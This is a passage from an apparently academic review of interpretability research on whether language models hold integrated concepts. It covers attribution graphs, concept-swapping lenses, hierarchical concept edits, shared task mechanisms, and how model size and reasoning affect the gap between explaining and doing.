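The description activated features for preeclampsia, including some that respond most strongly to the word itself, even though the word did not appear in the prompt. Pregnancy contributed most to activating these features, followed by blood pressure. The preeclampsia features then activated features for other symptoms of the disease. Features for another explanation, a disorder of the gallbladder or bile ducts, were also active, but more weakly.

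When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, the features for visual disturbances and other symptoms of preeclampsia switched off. The model now suggested asking about decreased appetite, which is common in gallbladder disease. If the model had associated pregnancy and high blood pressure directly with visual disturbances, suppressing the disease features should have made little difference. The new question made sense for the remaining diagnosis, so the intervention had removed preeclampsia from consideration without breaking the model.

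The model had therefore recognised a disease from a description and used it to infer what else to expect, apparently through the same features. An integrated concept would also guide how the model defines preeclampsia and corrects a mistaken definition, but the researchers did not test this. Their "preeclampsia" group included features for the word, for general discussion of the disease, and for its symptoms, so suppressing the whole group may have removed visual disturbances from the model's answer partly by weakening the symptom features directly. Suppressing each kind of feature separately would help show whether they work as one concept.

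The symptoms in this case were textbook ones, but some of the other cases were less clear. For a man with breathlessness and swollen ankles, the model sensibly suggested asking about chest pain. The features that promoted this answer included some for acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart, but his symptoms contributed only weakly to those features. Lindsey and colleagues could not tell whether the model was weighing this diagnosis against heart failure. They think it often applies many rules of thumb at once, some medically sounder than others.

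The researchers also looked at how the model writes rhymes. The first line of one couplet ended in "grab it". Before starting the second line, the model activated features for that sound, which activated features for "rabbit" and "habit". It then wrote a line ending in "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, it wrote a line ending in "habit" instead, with different words earlier in the line. In 25 other poems, they inserted features for "rabbit" or "green", and the model ended its line with the corresponding word 70% of the time.

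This differs from GPT-4o's attempt to rhyme "soft" with "out". Here the model did much more than repeat a definition of rhyme, because the sound of one line affected the whole of the next. But the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The model may not have planned the rest, or their method may have missed the plan.

### One concept in several languages

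Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese to investigate whether the model has a separate store of knowledge for each language.

The same features for smallness and for opposites were active in all three languages. They activated features for largeness, while other features represented the language and selected "large", "grand" or "大". Of the 27 features the researchers treated as multilingual, 20 were active for all three prompts, but only ten were influential enough to appear in all three simplified graphs.

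The researchers then changed each part separately. When they replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms, taken from an English prompt, the model answered each of the three prompts with a synonym of "small" in that prompt's language. Replacing the features for "small" with features for "hot" produced the opposite of "hot", again in the prompt's language. Replacing the language features changed the language of the answer but not its meaning. These results are strong evidence that the model used the same knowledge for all three prompts, though the synonym features took effect only at about four times their normal strength.

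To see whether this was typical, they recorded which features were active for paragraphs on many subjects and for translations of those paragraphs. If A and B are the sets of active features for a paragraph and its translation, the overlap is:

overlap = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Translations shared more features than unrelated paragraphs did, especially in the middle layers. The first and last layers were much more specific to each language, as we would expect if the model converts words into a common form and back. But features for largeness had stronger direct links to English words than to French or Chinese ones, so English seems to be the default.

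Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Language Representations Interact*, studied whether models keep a text's language separate from its other properties. They used eight European languages and three models with between 4 and 8 billion weights. For each of the 28 pairs of languages, they took many words and their translations and averaged the differences between the vectors with which a model represents its possible output words. This gave a direction such as "English to French". They compared two directions g and g′ with the product:

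gᵀΣ⁻¹g′

Σ⁻¹ corrects for correlations between some of the numbers in these vectors. A result near zero suggests that the two directions are independent. Most pairs of directions with no language in common gave results near zero, and the exceptions tended to involve related languages. Within a language family, closer relatives were also nearer to each other.

Marinov and colleagues conclude that languages are largely separable but not independent. Adding a language direction systematically changed the probabilities of individual words but gave only limited control over the text a model then wrote. Lindsey's group were more successful at changing the language of an answer, but the answer only had to be one word long, and they altered a whole group of features.

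### One change, several questions

If a model has a single concept of France, replacing it with China should change the answers to many different questions. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, tested this on newer Claude models, mainly Sonnet 4.5. They looked for the words that an internal state makes a model more likely to say, now or later. For each layer, they calculated how a small change in the activations h would affect the final layer, and averaged the result over a thousand texts:

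J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

Multiplying an activation by J and applying the model's usual last step gives a score for every word in its vocabulary. The researchers call this the Jacobian lens, after the mathematical name for a table of such effects. Each word also has a direction in the activations. To swap two concepts, such as "France" and "China", the researchers measure how far an activation points in each word's direction and exchange the two amounts, leaving the rest of the activation unchanged.

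In one example, the researchers asked the model for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. "Spider" appeared in the lens, although it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they swapped "spider" for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. The swap took effect at earlier layers than a direct swap of the two answers did. This suggests that the model identified the animal before it worked out the number of legs, and that the swap didn't work just because the "spider" direction already contained the number 8. On 50 similar prompts, these swaps produced the predicted answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5.

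The France test used the same swap, from "France" to "China", for each question, and the model then gave China's capital, main language and continent. The researchers repeated the experiment with other countries and with months, animals and number words, asking four kinds of question about each category. The predicted answer ranked first in 76 of 192 trials (40%), and in 101 (53%) when the swap was twice as strong.

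Random changes would rarely produce China's capital, so even a 40% success rate is good evidence that one representation can serve several questions. Most failures involved concepts that appeared only weakly in the lens before the swap. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for number words. The model may process small numbers in some other way, or the lens may represent them badly.

Gurnee and colleagues also found uses of a concept that the swap did not affect. They gave the model passages in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the activations for the question. The model then answered "French" when asked to name the language, and gave Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author who wrote in it. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish, and it could still detect a French sentence that the researchers had inserted. They found the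 same pattern across eight passages.

The model therefore used one representation to name the language and reason about it, but a different mechanism to write in it. The Spanish passage was still available, so the model could have copied the passage's style when writing. It could also have used the passage to name the language correctly, but its answer followed the altered representation instead. This result fits the hypothesis of partly coordinated mechanisms better than the hypothesis of one integrated concept.

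The same experiments give another reason for caution about probes. The researchers made a kind of probe for unspoken concepts such as "spider" and split it into a part that the lens could express in words and a remainder. The part in words accounted for only about 10–15% of the probe's variance, but swapping it changed the answer as predicted in 61% of trials, compared with 28% for the remainder. Most of what the probe picked up therefore had relatively little influence on the answer.

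### Pictures and words

Models that accept pictures allow a similar test of whether a concept is tied to one form. In *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, Huang and Wang (2026) extended the Jacobian lens to such models. They use "conscious" to describe how information becomes available for different tasks, and don't claim that the models have experiences. They made one lens for the part of a model that processes images and another for the part that combines images with text. Each lens translates internal states into a ranked list of words. For a photograph of a bicycle, a researcher can check whether "bicycle" is near the top of the list for a patch of the picture, and again just before the model answers a question about the picture.

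At first, the same uninformative words ranked near the top for many different pictures. Huang and Wang corrected this by subtracting the average activations for a set of ordinary photographs. They could then read off objects, as well as properties such as colour and material. Which of these was easiest to read just before the model answered depended on the question.

Both lenses have to produce words from the same vocabulary, so finding "bicycle" in both places does not by itself show that the model connects the two. The interventions are more convincing, because Huang and Wang could redirect the model's answers to questions that required several steps of reasoning by altering a concept inside it. The effect was generally stronger when they changed the directions for a set of words instead of only the direction for the concept's name, so a concept in these models seems to extend beyond the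 direction for any single word.

They also found that, during a model's training, concepts became readable early, but the model learned only later to bring forward the one that a question asked about. A probe or lens could therefore detect a concept before the model can use it reliably.

### Concepts arranged in hierarchies

Part of having a concept is knowing what follows from it, for example that if Tokyo is in Japan, it is also in Asia. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026) studied how models store such relations. Their examples covered places, people, organisations, living things and research topics, and they kept only relations that a model could already identify in a multiple-choice question.

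Given the words "Tokyo is part of", a model turns its activations for "Tokyo" into activations for "Japan" at a later layer. The researchers approximate this step with a linear formula:

R(s) = Ws + b

Here s is the activation for the smaller item and R(s) the one for the category above it. By running the formula approximately backwards, they obtain a direction v for each category, such as "part of Japan". They can then read a city's country by finding the direction that best matches its activations. They can also try to move the city to another country:

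h ← h + β‖h‖(v_new − v_old)

β sets the strength of the change. The table gives their results for Llama 3.1 8B alongside those for two simpler ways of finding the directions.

| Method | Category read correctly | Edit succeeded | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sakata and colleagues' method | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| Standard linear classifier | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.19 |
| Average activations per category | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.06 |

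An edit that moves Paris from France to Germany succeeds if the model then assigns a higher probability to "Germany" than to "France", even if another answer is more probable than both. The new method succeeded 56% of the time, compared with 0.14% for random directions of the same size. In a related test that compared all the answer choices, the new category was the most probable in only 31% of cases, up from 1% before the edit.

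To measure side effects, the researchers made the same change while asking about something in a third category. For example, they might apply the France-to-Germany change when asking about a city in Spain. In 21% of these tests, the change turned a correct answer into a wrong one. If the model kept the three countries entirely separate, this figure should be close to zero. Some of the errors may come from the size of the change, which could disturb the model whatever its direction.

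A category can be easy to read from a model but hard to change. On a set of questions that all four of their models could answer, Sakata and colleagues read the correct category for living things in Qwen3 14B 80% of the time, but changed it successfully only 12% of the time. For research topics in Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 53% and 12%. The models may have used other information to answer, or used the same information in a way that a linear formula doesn't capture.

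The researchers also tested whether changing a city's country in the model changes related facts about the city. They edited the model to place Tiberias in Morocco instead of Israel. The model then ranked Northern Africa above Western Asia as the city's region, and Africa above Asia as its continent, although the researchers had not edited those relations separately. We would expect this if the model had a concept of being in Morocco and inferred the right consequences from it.

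Across all the places tested in Llama 3.1 8B, the model still gave the right region and continent 85% of the time when the old and new countries were in the same region. When the country, region and continent all had to change, the new country overtook the old one 30% of the time, the new region 56% and the new continent 63%. The model therefore often moved a city to another continent without moving it to the new country, so it can't always have worked out the continent from the country. The direction for "part of Morocco" may also contain information about Africa, which could change the continent directly.

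The models also did not seem to have one general representation of category membership. Sakata and colleagues found that a formula trained on one subject could often read categories in another but was much worse at changing them. Each subject had its own set of effective directions, though the sets were arranged similarly.

### How much of a model the methods capture

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The preeclampsia and opposite-of-"small" examples are among these successes, so they show that a model can work this way but not how often it does. Even in these cases, the replacement model only approximates the original. The graphs represent the difference between the two with "error nodes", which nobody can interpret.

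The graphs also leave out how the model selects which earlier words to draw on. In the opposites example, the features for "opposite" helped turn "small" into "large" through this selection. The researchers could infer that the connection existed, but their graph could not show how it worked.

People also have to decide what each feature stands for. One feature in the Texas group responded to text about Texas law and government. "Texas" is a reasonable label when the question is about state capitals, but the legal side of the feature might matter for another prompt. A single concept can also have many features, so a model may appear to use different knowledge for two prompts when it is using closely related parts of the same knowledge. Lindsey and colleagues therefore treat their estimates of how much a model shares across contexts as lower bounds.

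The basic Jacobian lens avoids hand-made labels, but it covers only concepts that a model can write as a single token. A term such as "accismus", which a model may have to write as several tokens, needs an extended version. The basic lens's directions also account for at most 10% of the variation in the activations at any layer. Much of the rest seems to concern grammar and other routine matters, but it could include conceptual knowledge that never takes the form of a word.

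Most of these experiments used small models or models that are now old. Marinov's, Ognev's and Sakata's groups used models with at most 14 billion weights, and the attribution graphs come from a model released in 2024. The Jacobian lens experiments used larger and more recent Claude models, though not the strongest available in late 2026.

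## Whether explaining and doing share the same internal mechanisms

When asked for 36 + 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 95. Asked how it got this, it said it had added the ones (6 + 9 = 15), carried the 1 and then added the tens, which is the method taught in schools. Lindsey and colleagues traced the calculation with an attribution graph and found that the model had used a different method. Some of its features estimated that the sum was near 92, while others used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that it ended in 5. Together, these two results give 95.

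The explanation correctly describes how to add, so the case doesn't show that the model lacked the concept. But the model didn't get its answer by the method it described. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests a reason. Claude may have learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people had written, but it had to learn to add "in its head" without such guidance.

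The philosophers Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, use this example to illustrate weak cross-capacity integration. Cross-capacity integration is their term for the degree to which abilities such as explaining, doing and spotting errors occur together and share a basis. These abilities are fairly well integrated in people, because the principles a person states usually guide what she does. A teacher relies on this when she hears a pupil explain how to carry digits and assumes he can do it.

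Claude may still use some of the same features to explain the sum and to calculate it, since both involve 6 + 9. This is unclear because Lindsey and colleagues traced how the model reached "95" but not how it wrote "6 + 9 = 15". The features for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 also contribute to other tasks. They were active when the model predicted the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal was founded in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced these features with ones for adding two numbers that end in 9, the model predicted 1998. The model can therefore reuse the last-digit rule in other tasks, although it didn't mention the rule when it explained its method.

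### One adding mechanism for numbers, months and hours

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found more extensive reuse in Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the model questions such as which month comes six months after August. Its activations arrange the months in a circle, so it could start at August and move six places round, much as Nanda's small network added numbers by rotation. Instead, it turned the month into a number and used ordinary addition:

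six months after August → 6 + 8 = 14 → February

To confirm this, the researchers copied the activations that held the sum from one run to another. When they copied them from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". These transfers gave the expected answer at least 40% of the time for months, weekdays and hours alike. The researchers also copied activations from questions about months into unrelated addition problems, and those from the August question led the model to answer 14, or sometimes 114. Over 60% of transfers in this direction worked, counting answers that were too high by 100. The model never answered with the name of a month, so at this stage it was working with a number.

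Much of the adding depends on 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in layer 18. Switching them off reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other neurons in that layer reduced it only to 86%. With one exception, the neurons that mattered for months, weekdays and hours were among these 28.

Together, the neurons represent a sum n as a position on several circles. On a circle with period T, the position is:

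angle = 2πn / T

The periods are 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. 14 has the same position as 4, 9 and 19 on the circle with period 5, but the other circles distinguish these numbers. All the periods suit decimal arithmetic, and none matches the 12 months, 7 days or 24 hours in the questions.

Feucht and colleagues also found that Llama had computed the correct sum for some questions it answered wrongly. It often failed on questions such as which month comes twenty months after October. When the researchers copied activations from the month questions it got wrong into addition problems, the correct sum (30 in this example) appeared in 63% of cases. In those cases, Llama had failed to convert the sum into the correct month (here, June).

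This is strong evidence that one piece of knowledge can serve several tasks, although it comes from a single model and covers only addition. But all the tasks required Llama to do addition, and Feucht and colleagues did not test whether the same neurons contribute when it explains addition. They did find that Llama could not do explicit arithmetic modulo 12, so its ability to count months did not extend to a formal statement of the same problem.

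### Describing a task and showing it

A user can ask a model for opposites by describing the task ("The antonym of push is") or by giving a few pairs of opposites and then a new word. The description works like a definition and the pairs are examples, so a model with an integrated concept of opposites should draw on the same knowledge for both.

In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of prompt on 17 simple tasks. They studied attention heads, the components that bring in information from earlier tokens. They translated each head's output into words and found that, for some heads, the words described the task. For the prompt about "push", these heads' outputs translated to words such as "opposite" and "reverse" rather than an answer such as "pull".

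On average, 73% of the heads that named a task did so for both kinds of prompt. The threshold was lenient, because a head qualified if one of its top ten words matched a prepared list in at least 10% of the prompts. The researchers therefore also tested whether the heads affected the model's answers. They recorded the heads' average activations on prompts that asked for capital cities and copied them into a prompt such as "Japan:", which doesn't specify a task. The model then gave the capital more often, and activations from descriptions worked about as well as activations from examples. Activations from a related task, such as naming currencies, did not have this effect.

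The heads accounted for between 10% and 90% of the model's performance, depending on the task, so they are only part of the mechanism. Yang and colleagues also note that Guy Davidson and others looked for a different kind of internal task signal and found mostly separate heads for descriptions and for examples. Both results could be right, since a model can contain a shared signal alongside separate ones.

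The shared heads also help explain some failures. They were less active on prompts the model got wrong, and strengthening them corrected some of its answers. In one prompt, the model had to name the producer of the Bluesmobile, a car from a film, after seeing the pairs "Siri: Apple" and "Hwasong-6: North Korea". It answered "America" instead of "Dodge". North Korea is both the producer and the country of origin of the Hwasong-6 missile, and ambiguous examples like this also activated heads for naming a product's country.

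These experiments are good evidence that a description can guide use through a shared mechanism. However, the model was reading the description, and it might rely on a different mechanism when it writes one.

### The "split-brain" claim

*Comprehension Without Competence* (Zhang, 2025) argues that language models have separate pathways for explaining a procedure and carrying it out, and calls this "computational split-brain syndrome". In its opening example, Claude Sonnet 4 answered that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. But when asked how to compare decimals, the model explained how to line up the decimal points and compare the digits from left to right, then correctly compared the same two numbers as an illustration. That correct comparison weakens the claim, because the model did carry out the procedure once it had written it down.

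Zhang attributes the separation to training. A model learns to predict both "to multiply two numbers, first…" and "56 × 76 = 4256", but nothing in the training task requires it to use the instruction to get the product. To test for separate pathways, Zhang wrote 250 arithmetic problems in three forms: an instruction, an equation, and a sentence that reported the result, such as one about a worker who makes 56 parts a day for 76 days. Zhang then compared the activations for each form in the 2023 model LLaMA2-7B-chat. The activations for instructions formed one group, and those for equations and sentences were closer to each other than to those for instructions.

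There are simpler explanations for this grouping. The equations and the sentences both report a finished calculation, whereas an instruction tells someone what to do, so the model could have separated them only by the kind of text. The equations also included their answers, so the model did not need to calculate anything. Zhang also did not alter either group of activations to see what depended on it. Two texts can produce different activations and still engage the same mechanism later, as descriptions and examples did in the experiments by Yang and colleagues.

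Zhang also makes the stronger claim that models have no general procedures for arithmetic and only store patterns. The 28 neurons that Feucht and colleagues found are evidence against this, at least for adding small numbers. Part of Zhang's theoretical argument is also mistaken. Multiplication belongs to TC⁰, roughly the class of problems that circuits with a fixed number of layers can solve, but Zhang places it outside that class and concludes that a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, cannot multiply in one pass.

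### Command of language and other abilities

A model might write a fluent definition using little more than its command of language, but need different mechanisms to apply the definition. Kyle Mahowald and colleagues distinguish *formal* linguistic competence, which covers grammar, word forms and word meanings, from *functional* competence, which includes reasoning, factual knowledge and keeping track of a situation. They argue that the two depend on different regions of the human brain.

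In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) looked for a similar division in five models with 2 to 8 billion weights each. They chose five formal and five functional tasks. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that kept at least 85% of the model's performance when they disrupted everything outside it.

They compared the circuits in two ways. Overlap is the share of the two circuits' combined connections that appear in both. Cross-task faithfulness measures how well the circuit for one task performs another:

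F = (m_C − m₀) / (m − m₀)

Here m is the whole model's score on the other task, m₀ is its score with everything disrupted, and m_C is its score with only the circuit intact. A value of 1 means the circuit does as well as the whole model.

| Pair of tasks | Median overlap | Median cross-task faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Both formal | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Both functional | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| One of each | 0.11 | 0.01 or 0.05, depending on direction |

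The second measure gives some support for a division between formal and functional abilities. The tasks also fell into separate groups when the researchers compared which circuits could perform them. But the division is weak, because even tasks of the same kind mostly had different circuits. A circuit for one formal task typically recovered only about a tenth of the model's performance on another formal task.

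The circuits for naming a country's capital and for naming the country a capital belongs to had an unusually high overlap, at 0.43. The tasks use the same facts in opposite directions, but more than half of the connections in the two circuits were not shared. Completing sentences such as "Roses are a type of" came closest to testing a concept. Hanna and colleagues counted this task as formal, but its circuit included a large part of the circuits for several functional tasks, so it doesn't fit neatly into either category.

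Low overlap between the circuits for two tasks is also weaker evidence of separate knowledge than it appears. Queloz and Beckmann describe a 2026 study by Chen and colleagues, who searched GPT-2 twenty times for a circuit for the same task, discouraging the search from reusing connections. They found several circuits with little in common. Two tasks may therefore appear unrelated only because the search happened to find a different circuit for each.

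### Sound knowledge that does not control the answer

A model may answer wrongly even when it contains a mechanism that gives the right answer. *Failure by Interference* (Rai, Moran and colleagues, 2025) studied this with closing brackets in computer code. The fragment `print(str(str(str(456` needs four closing brackets, which the models could write as a single token. All seven models tested were always right when the code needed one or two brackets, but the GPT-2 models were never right when it needed four.

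Each component of a model adds to the scores of the possible next tokens, and the token with the highest total is the most probable. Rai and colleagues measured how often each component favoured the right number of brackets. In CodeLlama-7b, one attention head was right almost 100% of the time, while the whole model averaged 96%. That head relied mostly on the first function name that still lacked a closing bracket. Many other components favoured the right number in only one kind of prompt and added noise in the others.

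The researchers then strengthened the most reliable components by multiplying their output by 1.1 to 2. This raised the accuracy of some models from 0% to around 100% without harming their general ability to write code. The same method improved one model's arithmetic by about 20 percentage points.

These results show that a model can have useful mechanisms even when it answers wrongly, but a component can score well without using any information about the brackets in the code. For example, a component that always favoured four brackets would be right whenever the code needed four. Rai and colleagues allowed for this by preferring components that worked on several kinds of prompt. However, CodeLlama's head was the only component in any of the seven models that reached 70% on all four kinds, so the components they strengthened in the other models were less general.

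A similar conflict occurs in logical reasoning. *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models* (2024) identifies a circuit that processes syllogisms regardless of their subject matter, and other attention heads that bring in common-sense knowledge and can distort the result. Queloz and Beckmann give the example "All apples are vegetations; all vegetations are institutions; therefore some apples are institutions." This argument is valid as long as apples exist, but the model is less likely to accept it than an equally valid one about apples and fruit. People also accept plausible conclusions more readily, so the error is not by itself evidence that a model lacks a concept people have.

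In other cases, the right knowledge is active but the model applies it in the wrong place. Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a small model to predict the turns of taxis in Manhattan. Nearly all its turns were legal, but a few implied streets that couldn't exist. The model also did much worse when the researchers repeatedly forced the taxi away from its destination. They concluded that the model had not recovered the city's street map.

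Queloz and Beckmann disagree, citing a forthcoming analysis with Freitas. They report recovering an accurate map from the model's activations and tracing the model's errors to how it located the taxi. On journeys unlike those in training, the signal for the taxi's position was too weak, so noise could activate the wrong intersection. Recovering a map doesn't by itself show that the model uses it, because information can be usable without being used, a distinction Baker and colleagues draw. Queloz and Beckmann's interpretation therefore depends on how well they traced the errors.

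### Understanding spread over many mechanisms

Queloz and Beckmann argue that, given these findings, we need a different idea of understanding. We usually assume that a single underlying understanding of a subject supports everything a person can do with it. They call language models "polyphonic" because many mechanisms of uneven quality contribute to each answer. They compare a model to a jury whose members change every day. Each group reads the earlier groups' notes and adds its own, some careful and some mistaken, until the last group returns one verdict.

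This affects what researchers can infer from a model's mechanisms. If they find a circuit that solves a task but is inactive in some case, the model may still have solved that case soundly by another route. GPT-2 Small completes "When John and Mary went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", and if researchers suppress an attention head that copies her name, other heads in later layers compensate. Finding a rule of thumb also doesn't show that the model lacks understanding. The rule that 36 + 59 ends in 5 is not enough to find the sum, but it is part of a method that gives the right answer.

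Queloz and Beckmann argue that a model understands what it is doing in a given case if its output comes from *sound circuitry*, meaning mechanisms that reflect the structure of the subject well enough to give reliable answers when the model uses them properly. This requires four conditions, and they give examples of how each can fail.

| Condition | How it can fail | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sound mechanisms are present | The model relies on a shortcut | GPT-2 judged film reviews by the actors they named |
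| The case activates them | They stay inactive | Llama 3's rules for arithmetic respond only to certain ranges of numbers |
| The model applies them correctly | It applies them to the wrong thing | The taxi model had the right map but misplaced the taxi |
| They control the output | Other mechanisms outweigh them | Models favoured the wrong number of brackets |

They also distinguish the *depth* of a model's understanding, meaning how accurate and general its mechanisms are, from its *hold*, meaning how reliably those mechanisms control what the model does. A patchy test score can come from deep understanding with a weak hold or from shallow understanding with a firm hold. A developer would need to know which, because more training on the subject might help a model with shallow understanding but do little for one that has the right mechanisms and fails to use them.

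Queloz and Beckmann apply this account to GPT-4o's failed attempt to rhyme "soft" with "out", which Mancoridis and colleagues treat as a façade of understanding. Queloz and Beckmann reply that the model had some understanding, since it could explain the rhyme scheme and recognise the error. When it wrote the line, the right mechanism may have been missing, inactive, misapplied or outweighed, and we can't tell which from its answers. Claude 3.5 Haiku planned rhymes in advance, which shows that knowledge of rhyme can control a model's writing. But that doesn't establish what happened in GPT-4o, whose activations outside researchers can't inspect.

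Researchers could use this account to explain away almost any failure, because a large network has so many components that a long enough search may well find one that gives the right answer. The diagnosis is more convincing if it leads to a successful prediction. For example, researchers could identify a mechanism for rhyme using one set of poems, use its strength to predict which new poems the model will get wrong, and then check.

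### Whether unused knowledge is a concept

Someone who agrees with Mancoridis and colleagues could accept all these findings and still deny that GPT-4o had the concept of a rhyme scheme. They could argue that a concept is supposed to determine what counts as an instance, and GPT-4o's knowledge of rhyme did not determine which word it wrote. If having a concept is having an ability, as Dummett thought, then knowledge that never affects what someone does is not a concept. This reply is especially strong against the bracket experiments. The models had useful components, but Rai and colleagues had to work out which ones to trust, using prompts with known answers, and then strengthen them.

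Queloz and Beckmann's own definition of understanding requires sound mechanisms to control the output, which implies that GPT-4o did not understand what it was doing when it wrote "soft". They also say that whether understanding shown in explaining carries over to doing is a separate empirical question, so they can credit GPT-4o with understanding rhyme schemes when it explains them but not when it writes. But knowledge that works for explaining and not for writing is not reusable across contexts as a concept should be, so it is certainly not an integrated concept.

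However, not every failure proves that a concept is missing. We say that a person who writes "their" when she means "there" still knows the difference, because she usually writes the right word and can correct the mistake when she rereads the sentence. We can apply the same standard to models by asking what it takes to get them to use what they know. In the experiments by Yang and colleagues, an ordinary user could do this by adding more examples to the prompt, which generally made the task heads more active and the answers more accurate. With the bracket models, a researcher had to alter their activations. GPT-4o rejected the rhyme as soon as someone asked about it, but the published example ends without a request to revise the poem.

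## Whether size, longer reasoning or a different architecture closes the gap

A developer can try to close the gap by making a model larger, having it write out its reasoning before it answers, or changing its design or training. New commercial models usually combine several of these changes, so studies that change one thing at a time give better evidence than comparisons between such models. In Singh's market experiments, for example, GPT-5-mini reasoned in writing and GPT-4.1-mini did not, but the two models were also trained differently, so the comparison can't show what the reasoning contributed.

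### Larger models in the same family

Xia and colleagues gave their definition-to-word test to several sizes of two model families. The table shows how many English words each model failed to produce in 21 attempts, and the ratio of those it recognised to those it didn't.

| Model | Words never produced | Recognised per unrecognised word |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 29.4% | 13.2 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 24.7% | 12.7 |
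| Qwen2.5 32B | 23.3% | 16.1 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 18.7% | 14.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23.3% | 7.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 14.5% | 7.8 |

Larger models failed less often, but the ratio shows no steady trend. From the smallest to the largest model in each family, the number of missed words fell by 36% for words the model recognised and by about 40% for words it didn't.

For facts, size seems to help more with storage than with recall. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it in its original context, and as recallable if the model could also answer four questions about it, two of them reversed. As Google's Gemma 3 grew from 1 to 27 billion weights, the share of facts it had not stored fell from 85% to 23%. The share it had stored but couldn't recall without written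 reasoning rose, peaking at 40%. Some of this rise was inevitable, because the smallest model had stored only 15% of the facts and its share couldn't exceed that. But GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which had stored at least 95% of the facts, still failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them without written reasoning.

Another comparison within Gemma 3 is more favourable to the idea that size narrows the gap. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) measured knowledge of grammar both from the probabilities a model assigns to text and by asking the model about grammar. In the languages with the most training text, the difference in accuracy between the two measures shrank from 47 percentage points in the smallest model to 7 in the largest. Google had not yet trained these versions to answer questions, so the small models may have struggled with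 the question format rather than the grammar.

### Whether the remaining mistakes are consistent

A larger model makes fewer mistakes, but those that remain may be more erratic. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked models the same questions at least 30 times and split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

error-incoherence = variance / error

Bias is the error in a model's average answer, and variance measures how much its attempts differ from that average. A model that always gives a haiku's second line eight syllables has an error-incoherence of 0. For a model whose attempts scatter around the correct seven, the figure approaches 1.

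Hägele and colleagues tested Alibaba's Qwen3 models, with up to 32 billion weights, on MMLU exam questions. They measured each question's difficulty by the length of the largest model's reasoning on it. As the models grew, error-incoherence fell on easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest ones, although the trend on the hardest questions was noisy.

The larger models were still more accurate on the hardest questions. Their bias fell faster than their variance, so variance made up a larger share of the remaining error. For example, if bias² falls from 0.30 to 0.10 and variance from 0.10 to 0.08, the total error falls from 0.40 to 0.18, but error-incoherence (variance's share of the total error) rises from 25% to 44%.

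A model with a single wrong concept should keep making the same mistake, so these erratic errors are hard to explain as integrated but incorrect concepts. But the errors may only show that the model doesn't know the answer, since a student who guesses will also answer differently each time.

In a more controlled experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained models of different sizes to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Bias again fell faster than variance as the models got larger. The researchers suggest that models learn the right objective sooner than they learn to follow it reliably over many steps. This resembles the gap between stating a principle and carrying it out, though these models were trained only on numbers.

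Consistency can also improve for an uninteresting reason. Mohammad and Hasan (2026), in *Coherence Under Commitment*, gave small models 204 logic problems. They asked whether the premises implied a conclusion, and separately whether they implied its negation. If p and q are the probabilities that the model answers "yes" to these questions, then:

commitment = p + q

contradiction = max(0, p + q − 1)

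A model that always answers "no" has a perfect contradiction score of 0. Average contradiction fell from 0.17 in the version of Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion weights to 0.03 in the version with 3 billion, but commitment also fell, by 83%. The larger model took a side on only 7.4% of the problems, compared with 30.9% for the smaller one, and was slightly less accurate (38% against 40%).

Saying "no" twice is correct when the premises leave the matter open, as they did in 62 of the problems. But the larger model was about as likely to avoid taking a side when the premises settled the question. The comparison covers only two small models answering without written reasoning, so it is weak evidence about commercial models. It does show that researchers studying how consistency varies with size need to check whether the larger model still takes a side.

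### Why larger models learn rarer things

The word "analogy" appears constantly in training text, while "accismus" hardly ever does, and size may matter more for rare concepts like accismus. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) tested how size affects the learning of rare material in *Why Larger Models Learn More* by mixing invented tasks into ordinary training text. In one task, they gave 100 random tokens a hidden order, and the model had to learn to compare any two of them. They trained models with between 4 million and 4 billion weights and varied how often examples appeared, from about a thousand in each batch of training text to one in every ten batches. They kept half of the possible examples for testing, so a model could not do well just by memorising the training examples.

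Larger models learned much rarer tasks than smaller ones and could apply what they learned to new examples. Huang and colleagues attribute this to common and rare material competing for the same weights. In a small model, updates from common material overwrite what the model learned from one rare example before the next arrives. A larger model has enough capacity to learn the common material well, after which that material produces only weak updates. The model therefore keeps more from each rare example and can build on it.

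They derive this first for a simplified model that can keep only N features. It keeps those with the highest utility:

utility = frequency of the task × how much of the task the feature explains

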